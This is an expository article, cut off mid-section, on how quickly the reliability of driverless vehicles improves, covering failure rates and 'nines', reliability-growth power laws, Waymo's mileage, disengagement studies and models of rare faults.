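# How fast the reliability of safety-critical autonomous systems improves

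## What reliability means for a driverless vehicle

A machine's reliability is how rarely it fails over a given amount of use. For a safety-critical autonomous system, which acts without a person in control and can injure or kill people when it fails, reliability largely determines whether anyone can put it into service. Driverless cars provide the most evidence on such systems. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and had prototypes on public roads soon afterwards, but Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) notes that thirteen years later the project had still not reached large-scale deployment. Part of the reason is that human drivers are already very reliable. American drivers cover about 90 million miles for each road death, whereas a car that completes a hundred ordinary trips without a mistake has covered perhaps 1,300 miles.

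Four American companies recur in this history. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several cities. Waymo says it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Tesla sells cars whose owners supervise its driving software, and in 2025 it began a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas. Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, builds a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until it lost its California permits over a crash in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. Waymo is the leader here, meaning that it already runs a driverless service at scale, and Tesla and Zoox are followers trying to reach that point.

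### Rates, distances and nines

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by the exposure, usually in millions of miles. Its inverse is the mean distance between failures. A fleet that has 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a failure rate of 2 per million miles and a mean distance between crashes of 500,000 miles. The chance of a crash on any one mile is 0.000002, so 99.9998% of miles pass without one.

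Engineers often count the nines in a percentage like that. Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, as when success rises from 99% to 99.9%. For a failure probability *p*, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*, which comes to 5.7 for this fleet. If the fleet gets down to 2 crashes in the same 10 million miles, its crash rate falls to 0.2 per million miles, the mean distance between crashes rises to 5 million miles, and the number of nines rises by one to 6.7.

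If crashes happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of driving *d* miles without one is e^(−*d*/*D*), where *D* is the mean distance between crashes. A car with a mean distance of 500,000 miles therefore has only a 37% chance of driving 500,000 miles without a crash.

Distances between failures are also harder to compare than they look. Waymo publishes crashes per million miles instead, and gives an example from the RAVE checklist, a list of good practice for studies of this kind. One system goes 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for its benchmark. Another goes 500,000 miles per crash, compared with 250,000 for its benchmark. Both go 250,000 miles farther per crash than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

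### How many nines depends on the unit

Vance wanted to know why machine learning had moved so fast in language and images while self-driving cars had not. Her answer was that the usual benchmarks judge a model by its average performance, whereas driving requires software to match people at their worst. The best models scored around 99.9% on a standard test of handwritten digits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached about 99.997% for a text-generation model. Human drivers, on Vance's estimate, do far better. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error per 10 billion decisions, or ten nines. (The essay's own percentage has eleven, which shows how easily one slips in.)

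The death rate used as the input is still about right. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road-safety regulator, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. The ten nines, however, depend on using the decision as the unit. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) estimated from a national survey that 260 million American drivers made 232 billion trips in 2024, covering 2.95 trillion miles in 96 billion hours, or about 12.7 miles a trip. These figures are enough to redo the calculation in other units.

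| Unit | Units per death, at one death per 100 million miles | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Decision (100 per mile) | 10 billion | 10 |
| Mile | 100 million | 8 |
| Trip | 7.9 million | 6.9 |
| Hour of driving | 3.3 million | 6.5 |
| One driver's year | 8,800 | 3.9 |

Every row describes the same roads and deaths, so people who disagree about whether driving takes seven nines or ten may agree completely about the facts. The choice of unit also changes how far behind the machines appear to be. Vance compared human drivers' fatal errors per decision with a very good deep-learning model's failures per piece of generated text, and put the drivers about five orders of magnitude ahead. Comparing the same model with deaths per trip shrinks the gap to a little over two orders of magnitude.

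A tenfold reduction in deaths adds one nine to every row, so "the fleet gained a nine" has a definite meaning even without a unit, although "the fleet has seven nines" does not.

Decisions are an especially imprecise unit, since nobody has measured whether drivers make 100 of them per mile. A planner that recomputes its path ten times a second makes roughly 1,200 decisions in a mile of city driving, and by that count the same death rate comes to eleven nines. Some commenters on the essay objected that a driver does not make 100 life-or-death choices per mile, because most driving decisions can be corrected a moment later. Others wanted some of the credit to go to the engineers who design forgiving roads and cars. Vance called the figures rough estimates and was confident that people would come out many orders of magnitude ahead under any method of calculation. She is probably right that the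 bar is very high, but miles are a better unit for measuring progress towards it because an odometer can count them.

A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo argues that a driverless fleet should be compared with the second figure, because the fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Using the first would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

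### Kinds of failure

A failure rate means little unless the type of failure is specified. The mildest type is a stoppage, in which a driverless car halts and cannot continue until a person moves it. A traffic violation, such as running a red light on an empty street, may harm nobody. Minor contact covers scrapes and dents, which American rules require companies to report. In 41% of the crashes Waymo has reported, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's velocity by less than 1 mph.

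Crash rates drop steeply as severity rises from injury to serious injury to death. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the kinds of road where it operates have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, and 0.21 crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, or one every 4.8 million miles. The national death rate is about 0.011 per million miles, or one death every 91 million miles. These rates come from different roads and do not count quite the same things, so the ratios between them are loose, but injury crashes are roughly 300 times as frequent as deaths, a difference of about two and a half nines.

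A system can be excellent on one of these measures and poor on another, partly because its developer can trade them off. A car programmed to stop whenever there is uncertainty will hurt few people but block many streets. California's regulator, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), treats the measures separately. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules under which companies report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and collisions, and police can cite a company for its cars' moving violations. A fleet that meets every crash target could still fail the emergency requirements, under which companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and, when officials close off an emergency zone, direct their cars out of it within two minutes.

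Results can also vary within one level of severity. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark overall, but 96% fewer for collisions between vehicles at intersections and only 48% fewer for front-to-rear collisions, whoever was at fault.

### What changes when the person leaves

The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the software steers, controls the speed, or does both while a driver watches the road and corrects it. At Level 3 the software does all the driving, but a person must stay ready to take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5 the system cannot rely on a person to take over, so if it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal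 risk condition. Level 4 systems drive only under stated conditions, a limit that Level 5 removes.

The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between a person and the software. They don't measure how well the software performs, so a Level 2 system that goes 10,000 miles without a correction is still Level 2. Supervised miles are driven with a person in the vehicle who is watching and able to take over. Driverless miles, which Waymo calls rider-only miles, are driven with no human driver or safety monitor in the vehicle.

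The standard illustrates the difference with a pair of examples in which a faulty brake caliper pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. With Level 2 assistance, the driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the feature off. In a Level 4 car, the system must detect the drift, correct it and keep driving in a reduced mode until it can stop safely. Removing the driver therefore removes the backup for the car's breakdowns as well as for bad driving decisions.

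Without a driver to catch its mistakes, the software may need to fail far less often. A supervised car crashes when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the driver fails to catch it, so its crash rate is roughly the rate of dangerous mistakes times the share that the driver misses. Suppose the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 1,000 miles, and the driver catches 999 of every 1,000 such mistakes. The car would crash once every million miles with the driver and once every 1,000 miles without. To match the supervised record, the software would have to make these mistakes a thousand times less often, which is three more nines of reliability.

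The share of software errors that drivers miss also changes over time. SAE International mentions complacency as a reason to monitor drivers, and a driver who has had nothing to correct for months can easily become complacent. A low crash rate over supervised miles therefore reflects both the software and the driver, and it puts only a weak limit on how often the software would crash without supervision.

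Counting disengagements does not solve this problem. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during testing, made by the system or by the safety driver. A nervous safety driver on difficult streets will disengage more often than a relaxed one on easy streets, even with identical software. California used to require companies to report disengagements but dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the counts mixed precautionary and routine interventions with serious ones and gave no "meaningful safety insights". Stakeholders had pressed for the change, partly to avoid burdensome over-reporting. Companies now report the cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.

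### The conditions attached to a failure rate

A failure rate applies to a particular operating domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds and weather in which a system is allowed to drive itself. The domain can be as small as in one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in cities with no appreciable snowfall. It excludes freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them so far. A developer can lower its failure rate without changing the software by avoiding the hardest roads, and can raise it by expanding onto them.

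The rate may also depend on people outside the car. Remote assistance is advice or confirmation that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. In a typical case, the car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The software still does the driving. If the remote person brakes and steers, SAE International calls it remote driving and does not count it as automation. Waymo says remote assistance helps it expand safely, so its record reflects how the software performs with this help available.

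The standard for judging whether a driverless vehicle is reliable enough is the human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo builds its version from police crash reports and mileage data for the areas it serves. It counts only passenger vehicles on the relevant road types and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because many crashes are never reported to police, it also adjusts the injury figure by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The benchmark varies greatly by location, with 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with 3 injury crashes per million miles would have a higher rate than human drivers in Phoenix but less than half the rate of those in San Francisco.

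The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and some of Vance's commenters thought a self-driving car should have to beat an alert driver instead. Both comparisons are reasonable. The average over all drivers shows whether replacing today's traffic would reduce crashes. An alert driver is a tougher standard, but the crash rate for alert drivers is harder to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert.

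### What a late gain costs

Vance remarked that each further nine of reliability typically takes another unit of engineering effort, an idea that Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, calls the "march of nines". Developers have to find a fault that may cause only one crash per 10 million miles, repair it without breaking something that already worked, and prove that the failure rate has fallen, which can take longer than the repair. After 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance.

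## How failure rates fall as experience accumulates

Karpathy explained the march of nines in October 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why self-driving had taken a decade. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and that "every single nine is a constant amount of work". A friend had given him a faultless ride around Palo Alto in a Google car in about 2014, and he had thought the product was close. He guessed that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there, from 2017 to 2022. That would be one nine every 20 to 30 months. He was well placed to know, but he was speaking from memory and didn't specify the type of failure or the unit in which he was measuring it.

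Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, took up the phrase in *The March of Nines*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He calls the idea that each nine takes equal work "workplace folklore" and reports a harsher view among some technologists, that each nine takes ten times as much time and money as the one before. He explains that each further nine requires new kinds of redundancy, monitoring and organisation, which are easy to resist while the current methods are working well.

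Kelly forecasts a much lower cost than the tenfold rule implies. He estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion so far and expects it to take at least another $25 billion, and another decade, before one person can look after 100,000 cars. If each additional nine of reliability cost ten times as much as the last, the next one alone would cost about $225 billion, or nine times everything spent so far.

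It is hard to say who is right, because "work" could mean miles, money, engineers' time or years, and these can grow at different rates. For example, a fleet twice as large covers the same distance in half the time. Comparing these measures requires a rule for how the failure rate falls as miles accumulate.

### The power law of reliability growth

Reliability engineers have used one such rule since 1962, when J. T. Duane of General Electric noticed a pattern in failure data from five types of system. SaRS's *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter from the Safety and Reliability Society, lists hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine among them. In each case engineers were modifying the design promptly after failures. On logarithmic scales, the failure rate fell along a straight line as testing time accumulated, which makes it a power law:

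failure rate = *k* × *E*^(−*a*)

Here *E* is the exposure so far (hours for a generator, miles for a car), *k* is a constant that sets the starting level, and *a* is the growth exponent. If exposure grows from *E*₁ to *E*₂, the failure rate changes by a factor of (*E*₂/*E*₁)^(−*a*). Setting this factor to one tenth gives the exposure needed for a nine:

*E*₂/*E*₁ = 10^(1/*a*)

| Growth exponent *a* | Growth in total exposure for one nine | Failures during each nine, relative to the previous nine |
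|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | the same |
| 0.6 | 46-fold | 4.6 times |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 10 times |
| 0.3 | about 2,150-fold | 215 times |

*Power law (Duane) model*, in an engineering handbook from NIST, the American standards institute, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical exponent for industrial improvement programmes. *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, from NASA, puts the usual range at 0.2 to 0.6. At 0.2, cutting the failure rate tenfold would take 100,000 times the exposure. The exponent tends to be below one because rarer kinds of failure take longer to show up.

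If work is measured in miles, each additional nine of reliability takes more work than the last. Even at an exponent of 1, the fleet must drive another nine times its total mileage to date to gain the next nine.

Engineers' time is different, and the table's last column gives a rough idea of it. Each nine covers 10^(1/*a*) times as many miles as the one before, at a tenth of the failure rate, so the number of failures along the way changes by a factor of 10^(1/*a* − 1). At an exponent of 1 that factor is 1, and the engineers have the same number of failures to investigate for every nine, which is Karpathy's rule. At 0.5 they have ten times as many, which is the harsher rule that Kelly passes on. People who disagree about the work per nine may therefore just have had experience of systems with different exponents. (Counting failures is a crude way to measure effort, since many of them repeat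 a known fault and a single obscure one can occupy a team for months.)

Larry Crow later turned Duane's line into a statistical model, known as Crow-AMSAA after the US Army office where he worked. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* describes Duane's model of growth as deterministic and Crow's as probabilistic. In Crow's model, failures arrive at random and only their underlying rate follows the line, so an analyst can estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood.

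Sources define β differently. NIST's *NHPP power law* uses β for the growth exponent *a*, so a higher β means faster improvement. ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* uses β for 1 − *a*, so a β of 1 means no improvement. A β of 0.4 therefore means that another nine of reliability takes 316 times the exposure under NIST's definition, but 46 times under ReliaWiki's.

A fleet's cumulative failure rate can also be mistaken for its current one. Duane worked with the cumulative rate, which is all failures so far divided by all exposure so far. The current rate is lower because the cumulative rate still includes the early period, when failures were more frequent. Under the power law, the current rate equals the cumulative rate multiplied by 1 − *a*, as ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* shows, so at an exponent of 0.5 it is half the cumulative rate. Waymo publishes a cumulative rate of 0.67 injury crashes per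 million driverless miles. If its crashes had followed a power law with that exponent, the current rate would be about 0.34.

### How a nine can take the same time each time

Karpathy's rule can also hold in years, provided that the fleet grows fast enough. Suppose cumulative miles multiply by *g* every year. After *t* years the failure rate has fallen by a factor of *g*^(*at*), which reaches ten when

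*t* = 1 / (*a* log₁₀ *g*)

The formula no longer contains the starting mileage, so each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time. Each nine still requires far more miles than the last, but the fleet grows fast enough to drive them in that time.

Waymo's total driverless mileage, for example, rose from 7.1 million miles in October 2023 to 271.3 million in June 2026, a 38-fold increase in 32 months, or 3.9-fold a year. At that growth rate, with an exponent of 0.5, adding a nine of reliability would take 3.4 years. The exponent is an assumption based on the range for industrial equipment, and Waymo's mileage provides no evidence for it.

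Driverless miles may also be the wrong measure of experience. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, noted that Waymo had by then driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Engineers learned from those miles too. Adding the 20 million to the starting and ending totals cuts the growth in experience to 2.4-fold a year and lengthens the time to gain a nine to 5.2 years. Adding the simulated miles would leave hardly any growth, although nobody thinks engineers learn as much from a simulated mile as from a real one.

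Growth has been slowing in any case. Waymo's total was 22.2 million miles in June 2024, according to The Verge Today, and 96 million a year later, according to EVMagz. That is 4.3-fold growth in one year, followed by 2.8-fold growth in the year to June 2026. At the later pace a nine takes 4.4 years instead of 3.1. The recent quarters look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, gives 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, and Waymo gives 220.6 million three months later, so the fleet added about 50 million miles in the first quarter of 2026 and 51 million in the second. (Some of the first-quarter gain probably comes from Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) included for the first time in the March analysis.)

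If the fleet stopped growing and simply drove 200 million miles a year, the arithmetic would change completely.

| Growth exponent *a* | Years for the next nine if total miles grow 3.9-fold a year | If they grow 2.8-fold a year | If the fleet drives a constant 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 134 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 2,900 |

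The last column covers only the next nine of reliability. At a constant 200 million miles a year and an exponent of 0.5, the nine after that would take a hundred times as long.

No fleet can grow exponentially for long. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and a fleet that started at 200 million miles a year and grew 3.9-fold annually would be driving all of them within about seven years. With an exponent of 0.5, that growth is enough to add two more nines of reliability. After that, the company would have to expand abroad or learn more from each mile to keep improving at the same rate.

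By the same formula, with an exponent of 0.5, Tesla's relevant experience would have had to grow between 6-fold and 16-fold every year for the company to gain a nine every 20 to 30 months, as Karpathy recalls. That may have been possible for a programme that started with little data and a large fleet of customers' cars. The exponent may also have been higher for the early nines, because common faults are quicker to find.

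Even if each nine of reliability takes the same time to reach, the driving behind it costs a hundred times as much as the driving behind the previous one, assuming a constant cost per mile. Fares can pay for some of that, which makes a commercial service a much cheaper way to accumulate miles than a test programme. Karpathy doubted in the same interview that Waymo's service was economical yet.

### Fitting growth curves to real failures

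All of this assumes that the failure rate keeps falling along the curve. The NASA paper objects that the Duane and Crow models assume improvement throughout a test, when it usually stops partway. Its example is a set of 56 failures that Crow used to illustrate reliability growth. A Duane line fitted to them has an exponent of 0.283. Another NASA paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, describes the same failures as a brief group of early failures followed by a constant failure rate.

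A cumulative failure rate can keep falling after a system has stopped improving. Suppose a fleet has 50 failures in its first million miles, after which engineers fix the worst faults and the rate stays at exactly 1 per million miles. The cumulative rate is 5.9 per million after 10 million miles and 1.49 after 100 million. A line through these two points on a log-log plot gives a growth exponent of 0.6, even though nothing improved between them. Exponents calculated from lifetime averages can therefore be misleading.

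California's disengagement reports have been the longest public series of failures for driverless cars. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, explain that industrial reliability data are often proprietary, which leaves academics with little else to work on. The weaknesses of disengagements as a measure also affect every curve fitted to them.

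Zhao and colleagues fitted eight software reliability growth models, including Duane's, to 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. These models treat a program as a collection of faults, each of which causes failures at random until an engineer removes it. After each disengagement, every model forecast the distance to the next one, using only the data up to that point. Some models persistently overestimated this distance, while others persistently underestimated it.

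The team then checked whether the forecast probabilities matched what happened. When a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance that the next disengagement will come within a certain distance, it should come within that distance about 30% of the time. Most of the models failed this check. The team then recalibrated them, correcting each new forecast based on the errors in the model's earlier forecasts. This removed much of the bias and brought the models closer together, at a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Because the reports gave only monthly totals, the team had to place each month's disengagements at random, and it repeated the analysis to see whether the placement affected the results.

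Growth models can forecast disengagements reasonably well once they have been checked and corrected. Zhao and colleagues recommend them for planning road tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe, mainly because the failure rate can trend downward even when some software updates make the car worse. A safety decision depends on the prediction for the latest version. If that version is much worse than earlier ones, the model's forecast will not reflect the change until the next failure, which will come surprisingly early. The disengagement rate can also fall because safety drivers become complacent, even if the car has not improved.

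The researchers allow that a growth model could supply a starting estimate for a separate safety analysis, provided that someone first removed the spurious disengagements and confirmed that the model's "99% confidence" statements came true about 99% of the time. People have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence levels.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, compared four companies over the two years from December 2017. By then the reports gave the exact date of each disengagement. Waymo's disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per thousand miles, and Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05. The rate for Pony AI, another robotaxi developer, appeared to fall from 10 to 0.1, but all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very little. Zoox's rate stayed at about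 0.6, though this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 58 disengagements in 98,000 miles.

Hong and colleagues modelled the failure rate per thousand miles as a function of the date, rather than of the miles driven, so their results don't include a growth exponent. The results do bear directly on whether each nine takes the same amount of time. In the Gompertz formula, one of three standard formulas they tried, the failure rate eventually falls by a fixed percentage each day. With their estimates for Waymo, this becomes a tenfold fall every 2.5 years, though uncertainty in the main parameter allows anything from 1.3 to 4.8 years. That is very close to what Karpathy described. In the Musa-Okumoto formula, the rate eventually falls in inverse proportion to time, so each nine takes ten times as many years as the last.

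The Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto formulas predict very different futures, but they fit the Waymo data almost equally well. On AIC, a standard score for comparing models in which lower is better, Gompertz got 2769.70 and Musa-Okumoto got 2769.78. A flexible curve with no fixed formula scored 2756.21, clearly better than either, but it can't predict what happens after the data end. The rate only halved over the two years of data, which was probably too small a change to show how long a tenfold fall would take.

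### An extrapolation to 10²¹ miles

Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, extrapolated much further. Paul Perrone runs a robotics company, and he used AI tools to help find the mathematics. His preprint combines estimates of computing power, testing and production time to predict when driverless vehicles of various kinds will arrive. The testing part is a power law with an extra factor for severity:

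failure rate = α × *t*^(−β) × *s*

Perrone calls this Crow-AMSAA, but his β is the growth exponent *a*, not Crow's β. The severity factor *s* is the average number of deaths per fatal failure, and *t* is the number of test miles, real or simulated. Reaching a target rate takes *t* = (α*s*/target)^(1/β) miles. With α = 0.01, *s* = 2 and a target of one death per 100 million miles, that is 4 trillion miles at an exponent of 0.5, or a little more than a year of all American driving. At an exponent of 0.3, it is about 10²¹ miles, or more than 300 million years of all American driving.

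Perrone did not fit either constant to data, although he says that engineers normally would. Read literally, α is the rate of fatal failures after a single mile of testing, so 0.01 means one every hundred miles. The extrapolation extends that guess over many orders of magnitude of exposure, and the exponent 1/β magnifies any error in it. For the preprint's actual timelines, he sets α at 0.0001 and β at 0.4 instead. The cut in α alone reduces the required miles by a factor of 100,000. The results are 10 billion miles for private cars, 57 billion for robotaxis and 559 billion for trucks. They differ only because he assumes that a fatal failure kills one person in a private car accident, two in a robotaxi accident and five in a truck accident.

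To convert miles into years, Perrone assumes that each programme tests a constant billion miles a year, real and simulated. After a small allowance for easier roads, robotaxis need 51 years of testing. Adding time for production and approval, he estimates that robotaxis will be broadly adopted in 2081 and trucks in 2253. He concedes that such late dates may mean the model is too conservative. Much of the delay comes from holding test mileage constant. If a programme began with a billion miles a year and doubled its mileage annually, it would accumulate 57 billion miles in about six years.

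The choice of exponent matters even more. If everything else in the robotaxi calculation stays the same, the required distance falls from 220 trillion miles at an exponent of 0.3 to 15 million miles at 0.6, the two ends of NIST's typical range. Waymo, which reported driving over 4 million miles a week, would cover the lower figure in less than a month. The formula is not much use for predicting a date, because its answer can change by a factor of about 15 million within the typical range of one input.

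Waymo's record provides at least a rough check on the formula. If Waymo's experience amounts to 10 billion miles, counting simulated miles in full as Perrone does, then α = 0.01 and an exponent of 0.5 give 20 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 54 over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles. An exponent of 0.3 gives about 5,400. Waymo's published rates imply roughly three crashes over that distance that killed or seriously injured anyone. Waymo drives in chosen cities and has remote assistance, whereas Perrone is asking about vehicles that can go anywhere. That difference might conceivably explain the gap at 0.5, but it can hardly explain the one at 0.3. The later constants give about five deaths over the same distance, which is too close to Waymo's record to rule them out.

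## Why rare situations come to dominate the remaining failures

Forecasts like Perrone's depend heavily on the growth exponent. In a simple model, the mix of common and rare faults that a system starts with determines this exponent.

### A list of faults

Suppose a driverless car has a list of fault types. Each type has a trigger, which is a situation that the software handles badly, and the fleet meets that trigger with probability *p* on any given mile. The car fails the first time it meets the trigger, and engineers then repair the fault perfectly. A fault survives *n* miles only if the fleet never meets its trigger over that distance, which has a probability of about e^(−*pn*). Each type contributes its rate *p* times its chance of having survived, so the expected failure rate is the sum over the whole list:

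failure rate after *n* miles = Σ *p* e^(−*pn*)

Bishop and Bloomfield built a theory of conventional software on this formula in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. They also assumed that the mix of situations stays the same and that removing one fault does not change the rates of the others.

The table applies the formula to an invented list of 1,440 fault types, in which the rarer types are more numerous. The last four columns give failures per million miles.

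| Number of types | Each occurs once per | At the start | After 1 million miles | After 10 million | After 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 miles | 100 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 million miles | 30 | 11 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 million miles | 10 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.0005 |
| 300 | 100 million miles | 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion miles | 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All 1,440 | | 144 | 24 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

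The two rarest groups cause about 3% of failures at the start, half after 10 million miles and practically all after 100 million. Their share grows because engineers have fixed nearly all the other causes of failure, not because these situations have become more frequent. People who work on driverless cars use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each very rare but together cause a substantial share of all failures.

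Repairs also become less valuable. In the first million miles, engineers make about 43 repairs, and each removes 2.8 failures per million miles on average. Between 10 million and 100 million miles, they make about 283 more, and each removes only 0.02 on average. By 100 million miles, the failure rate has fallen by almost 99%, although the fleet has not yet encountered 70% of the fault types on the list.

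### How the tail sets the exponent

After *n* miles, the fleet has found most of the faults that occur more often than once every *n* miles. Driving ten times as far clears roughly one more row of the table. If each row has *m* times as many types as the row above, and each type is a tenth as frequent, the remaining failure rate falls to about *m*/10 of what it was. The growth exponent is therefore

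*a* = 1 − log₁₀ *m*

In the table, *m* is about 3.2, which gives an exponent of 0.5. The failure rate falls slightly faster than that because the list stops at one occurrence per billion miles. If every row had the same number of types, the exponent would be 1. NIST considers a range of 0.3 to 0.6 typical, which corresponds to the number of types growing by a factor of 5 to 2.5 at each step. If the number grew tenfold at each step, the exponent would be zero and the failure rate would never fall, however many faults the engineers repaired.

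In a real list, *m* may change as the types get rarer. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield cite research suggesting that the rates of software faults follow a log-normal distribution. This distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the number of types rises with rarity, peaks and then declines. A fleet that had driven far enough to pass the peak would improve faster than before. It is not known whether driving has such a peak, or how many miles a fleet would have to drive to reach it.

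The best-known data on how often individual faults in real software cause problems for customers come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. Such a study needs records of how much customers used the software, which most collections of fault reports leave out. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that Adams had these records because IBM charged customers by machine use. About a third of the faults would each cause a problem only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters on one customer's machine, but across 10,000 machines it would cause a problem about twice a year.

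Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repairs came from removing a fairly small number of frequent faults, which turned up early in the software's life. Since repairs sometimes introduced new errors, he thought a typical user should leave most of the later-found faults alone until they caused trouble. IBM's failure rate nevertheless fell roughly in inverse proportion to time in use. That is an exponent of 1, which is better than NIST's typical range. A system can therefore have many very rare faults and still improve quickly, as long as the number of faults does not rise too steeply as they get rarer.

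### A ceiling on the remaining failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield also found a limit that holds whatever the individual rates are. The contribution of one fault, *p*e^(−*pn*), is small if *p* is large, because the fleet has almost certainly found the fault already. It is also small if *p* is tiny. To find the worst case in between, set the derivative with respect to *p* to zero:

e^(−*pn*)(1 − *pn*) = 0, so *p* = 1/*n*

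The most troublesome fault after *n* miles is therefore one that occurs once every *n* miles, and it contributes 1/(e*n*), where e is about 2.718. A system that started with *N* faults has an expected failure rate of at most

*N* / (e*n*)

For the 1,440 types in the table, the ceiling after 100 million miles is 5.3 failures per million miles, while the actual rate is 2.0. If a car has 1,000 fault types that could each kill someone, and its developer wants a ceiling of one fatal failure per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 37 billion miles. That would take about 184 years at 200 million miles a year.

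The true rate would probably be lower than the ceiling, which a system reaches only if all its faults have the same rate. For faults whose rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the ceiling is 4.2 times too high. They also calculate that the ceiling is *d* times higher if engineers need *d* failures to diagnose each fault.

The formula's minimum mean time to failure has been compared with several sets of data. In one experiment, researchers ran three programs written for the same task on random inputs and corrected the faults behind any disagreement. The programs had 31 distinct faults between them, and most of the times to failure were longer than the minimum. The worst exception came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced. For a telephone switch called Tropico-R, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times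 the minimum. It dropped later, apparently because the company was installing switches at new sites that used them differently. A driverless fleet entering a new city is in a similar position because it has driven no miles there, and some of the conditions that trigger failures may be new.

In these comparisons, however, Bishop and Bloomfield chose *N* with hindsight. They used the number of faults found in the experiment, and for the switch they assumed one and a half times the number already known. They suggest that in practice engineers could estimate *N* from the number of lines of code. This would hardly work for a neural network, whose mistakes don't come from errors in particular lines of code.

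### Koopman's two cars

The ceiling is of little use if *N* is enormous, and Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, thinks it probably is for driving. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) illustrates this with two examples, in effect two cars that each encounter an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

Suppose two self-driving cars each fail once every million miles on average. The first fails in 100 kinds of situation, each of which occurs once every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all, leaving the car almost free of failures. The second fails in 100,000 kinds of situation, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing those raises the mean distance between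 failures from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

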